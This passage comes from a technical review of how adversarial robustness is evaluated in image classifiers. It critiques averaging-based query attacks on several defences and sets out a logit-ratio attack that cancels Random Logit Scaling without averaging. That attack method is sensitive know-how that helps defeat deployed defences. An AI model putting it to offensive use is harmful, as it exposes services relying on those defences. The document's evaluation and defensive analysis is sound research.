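An evaluator who stopped at averaging ten outputs would have reported a 42.5% success rate against the widest scaling. Averaging 25 outputs raised the rate to 75.7% without using more queries. Against noise on the image, the attack was strongest at 25 outputs and weaker beyond that, probably because averaging more outputs left it too few steps.

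In a separate test, Dashtbani and colleagues raised the query budget from 1,000 to 10,000, and the success rate against the widest scaling rose only from 44.5% to 46.2%. They interpret this as a sign of genuine robustness. But the success rate would also barely change if the search had stalled, and the gain from averaging within the same budget favours this second explanation.

They also argue that a wider range of factors forces the attacker to average more outputs. This held for averages of up to ten outputs. For larger averages, the spread of s relative to its mean matters instead, and it is similar for the two ranges: 52% for 0.5–10 and 58% for 0.5–1,000. The two ranges also give nearly equal success rates at 50 and 100 outputs.

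An attacker who knows how the defence works may not need to average at all. The same factor multiplies every logit, so it cancels from a ratio:

$$\frac{s z_y-s z_j}{s z_{\max}-s z_{\min}}=\frac{z_y-z_j}{z_{\max}-z_{\min}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_j$ is the highest other logit. If the logits are 6, 4 and −2, the ratio is 0.25 for every s. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the margin does, so the attacker can minimize it with one noise-free query per step. If the model returns probabilities instead, the differences between their logarithms contain the same factor, and the ratio works unless rounding turns some probabilities into zero. Dashtbani and colleagues tested only averaging, so their highest success rates may be well below what this attack would achieve.

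They did design an attack, Pendulum, around the details of someone else's defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA). AAA gives the same answer every time, so averaging would have achieved nothing. It adjusts the logits so that the loss rises and falls like a wave, which traps attacks that only accept steps that lower the loss. Pendulum escapes each dip by reversing direction after a set number of failed steps. It raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average instead of 115.

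### A bias that averaging cannot remove

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, built another defence without randomness. Let f be the gap between the two highest probabilities, which the attacker tries to reduce, and let f̃ be the same gap in the altered output. For each image, the defence looks for the output that minimizes

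$$\left\langle \nabla_x f(x),\,\nabla_x \tilde f(x)\right\rangle$$

while keeping the predicted label and limiting the total change to the probabilities. The aim is for the altered scores to lead the attacker away from the direction that really reduces f.

The defence cut Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 network, for changes bounded per pixel. On an ImageNet vision transformer, it cut the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%.

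Javeri and colleagues say that averaging reduces variance but can't remove a deterministic bias. They are right, but this also makes an averaging attack a poor test of this defence, because averaging ten outputs uses ten queries to get the information in one and leaves the attack 100 steps instead of 1,000.

| Attack on the vision transformer | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Square Attack, per-pixel bound | 33.8% |
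| With ten outputs averaged | 24.0% |
| With Pendulum | 30.1% |

Javeri and colleagues don't state the type of bound for the last two attacks. If it was the same per-pixel bound, both "adaptive" attacks were weaker than the ordinary one. Pendulum, which was built for the waves in AAA, needed far more than 1,000 queries on average against that defence.

The reason for the defence's success is also uncertain. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the one implied by the altered scores. It was often near 50 degrees for ten ImageNet images and averaged 25 to 28 degrees for ten CIFAR-10 images. According to their theorem, the chance that a very small random step gets the wrong verdict is at least the angle divided by 180 degrees, or 28% for 50 degrees and about 15% for 27. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a small step along the misleading gradient still lowers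 the true gap. At 50 degrees, it does so at 64% of the best rate. Angles of this size would slow an attack, but they don't obviously explain a fall from 99% to 31%.

Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence "does not by itself establish causality". Their defence also changed the probabilities more than any of the four others they measured. Its total change averaged 0.58, compared with 0.11 to 0.33 for the others, so the size of the change may matter as much as its direction. An evaluator could test this by making equally large changes with a randomly chosen target direction.

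### What a failed query attack says about masking

Most of these attacks were adaptive only in the sense that they averaged.

| Defence | Attack | Did it use the defence's structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on probabilities | Averages of up to 100 | No |
| Random crop or rotation | Averages of 10 or 50 | No |
| Random Logit Scaling | Averages of up to 100 | No |
| AAA | Pendulum | Yes |
| Gradient Confusion | Averages of 10, and Pendulum | No |

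A query attack that beats a gradient attack is still a warning sign of gradient masking when the model is random, if its adversarial examples keep working on fresh draws of the model's randomness. A failed query attack is little evidence about masking if the noise was still larger than the score differences after averaging, if averaging left too few steps for the attack, or if the defence biases the scores in the same way every time.

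An evaluator can check whether a query attack's failure is evidence of robustness by running the same attack, with the same budget, on an ordinary network with the same randomness added. If the attack also fails on that network, it is too weak to test the defence. For example, the random ensembles of ordinary classifiers that Boytsov and colleagues attacked mostly withstood Square Attack but not PGD. A white-box evaluator can also fix the random values and repeat the query attack without noise.

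For defences that alter only the scores, the evaluator should add an attack that uses only the predicted label. Dashtbani and colleagues concede that Random Logit Scaling has little effect on such attacks, though these attacks usually need many more queries. Gradient Confusion also preserves the label, so the same reasoning applies, but the four attacks in its main tests all relied on scores.

How much this counts against a defence depends on what its designers claim. Random Logit Scaling and Gradient Confusion are meant for models behind an online service, where the attacker sees only outputs and may have to pay for each query. Such a defence is supposed to hide useful information, so showing that it masks gradients doesn't refute it. The relevant evidence is how often an attack designed for that defence succeeds within a stated number of queries. If the designers claim white-box robustness,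 withstanding many queries isn't enough, because a white-box attacker can remove a wrapper that only alters the scores and compute gradients on the network underneath.
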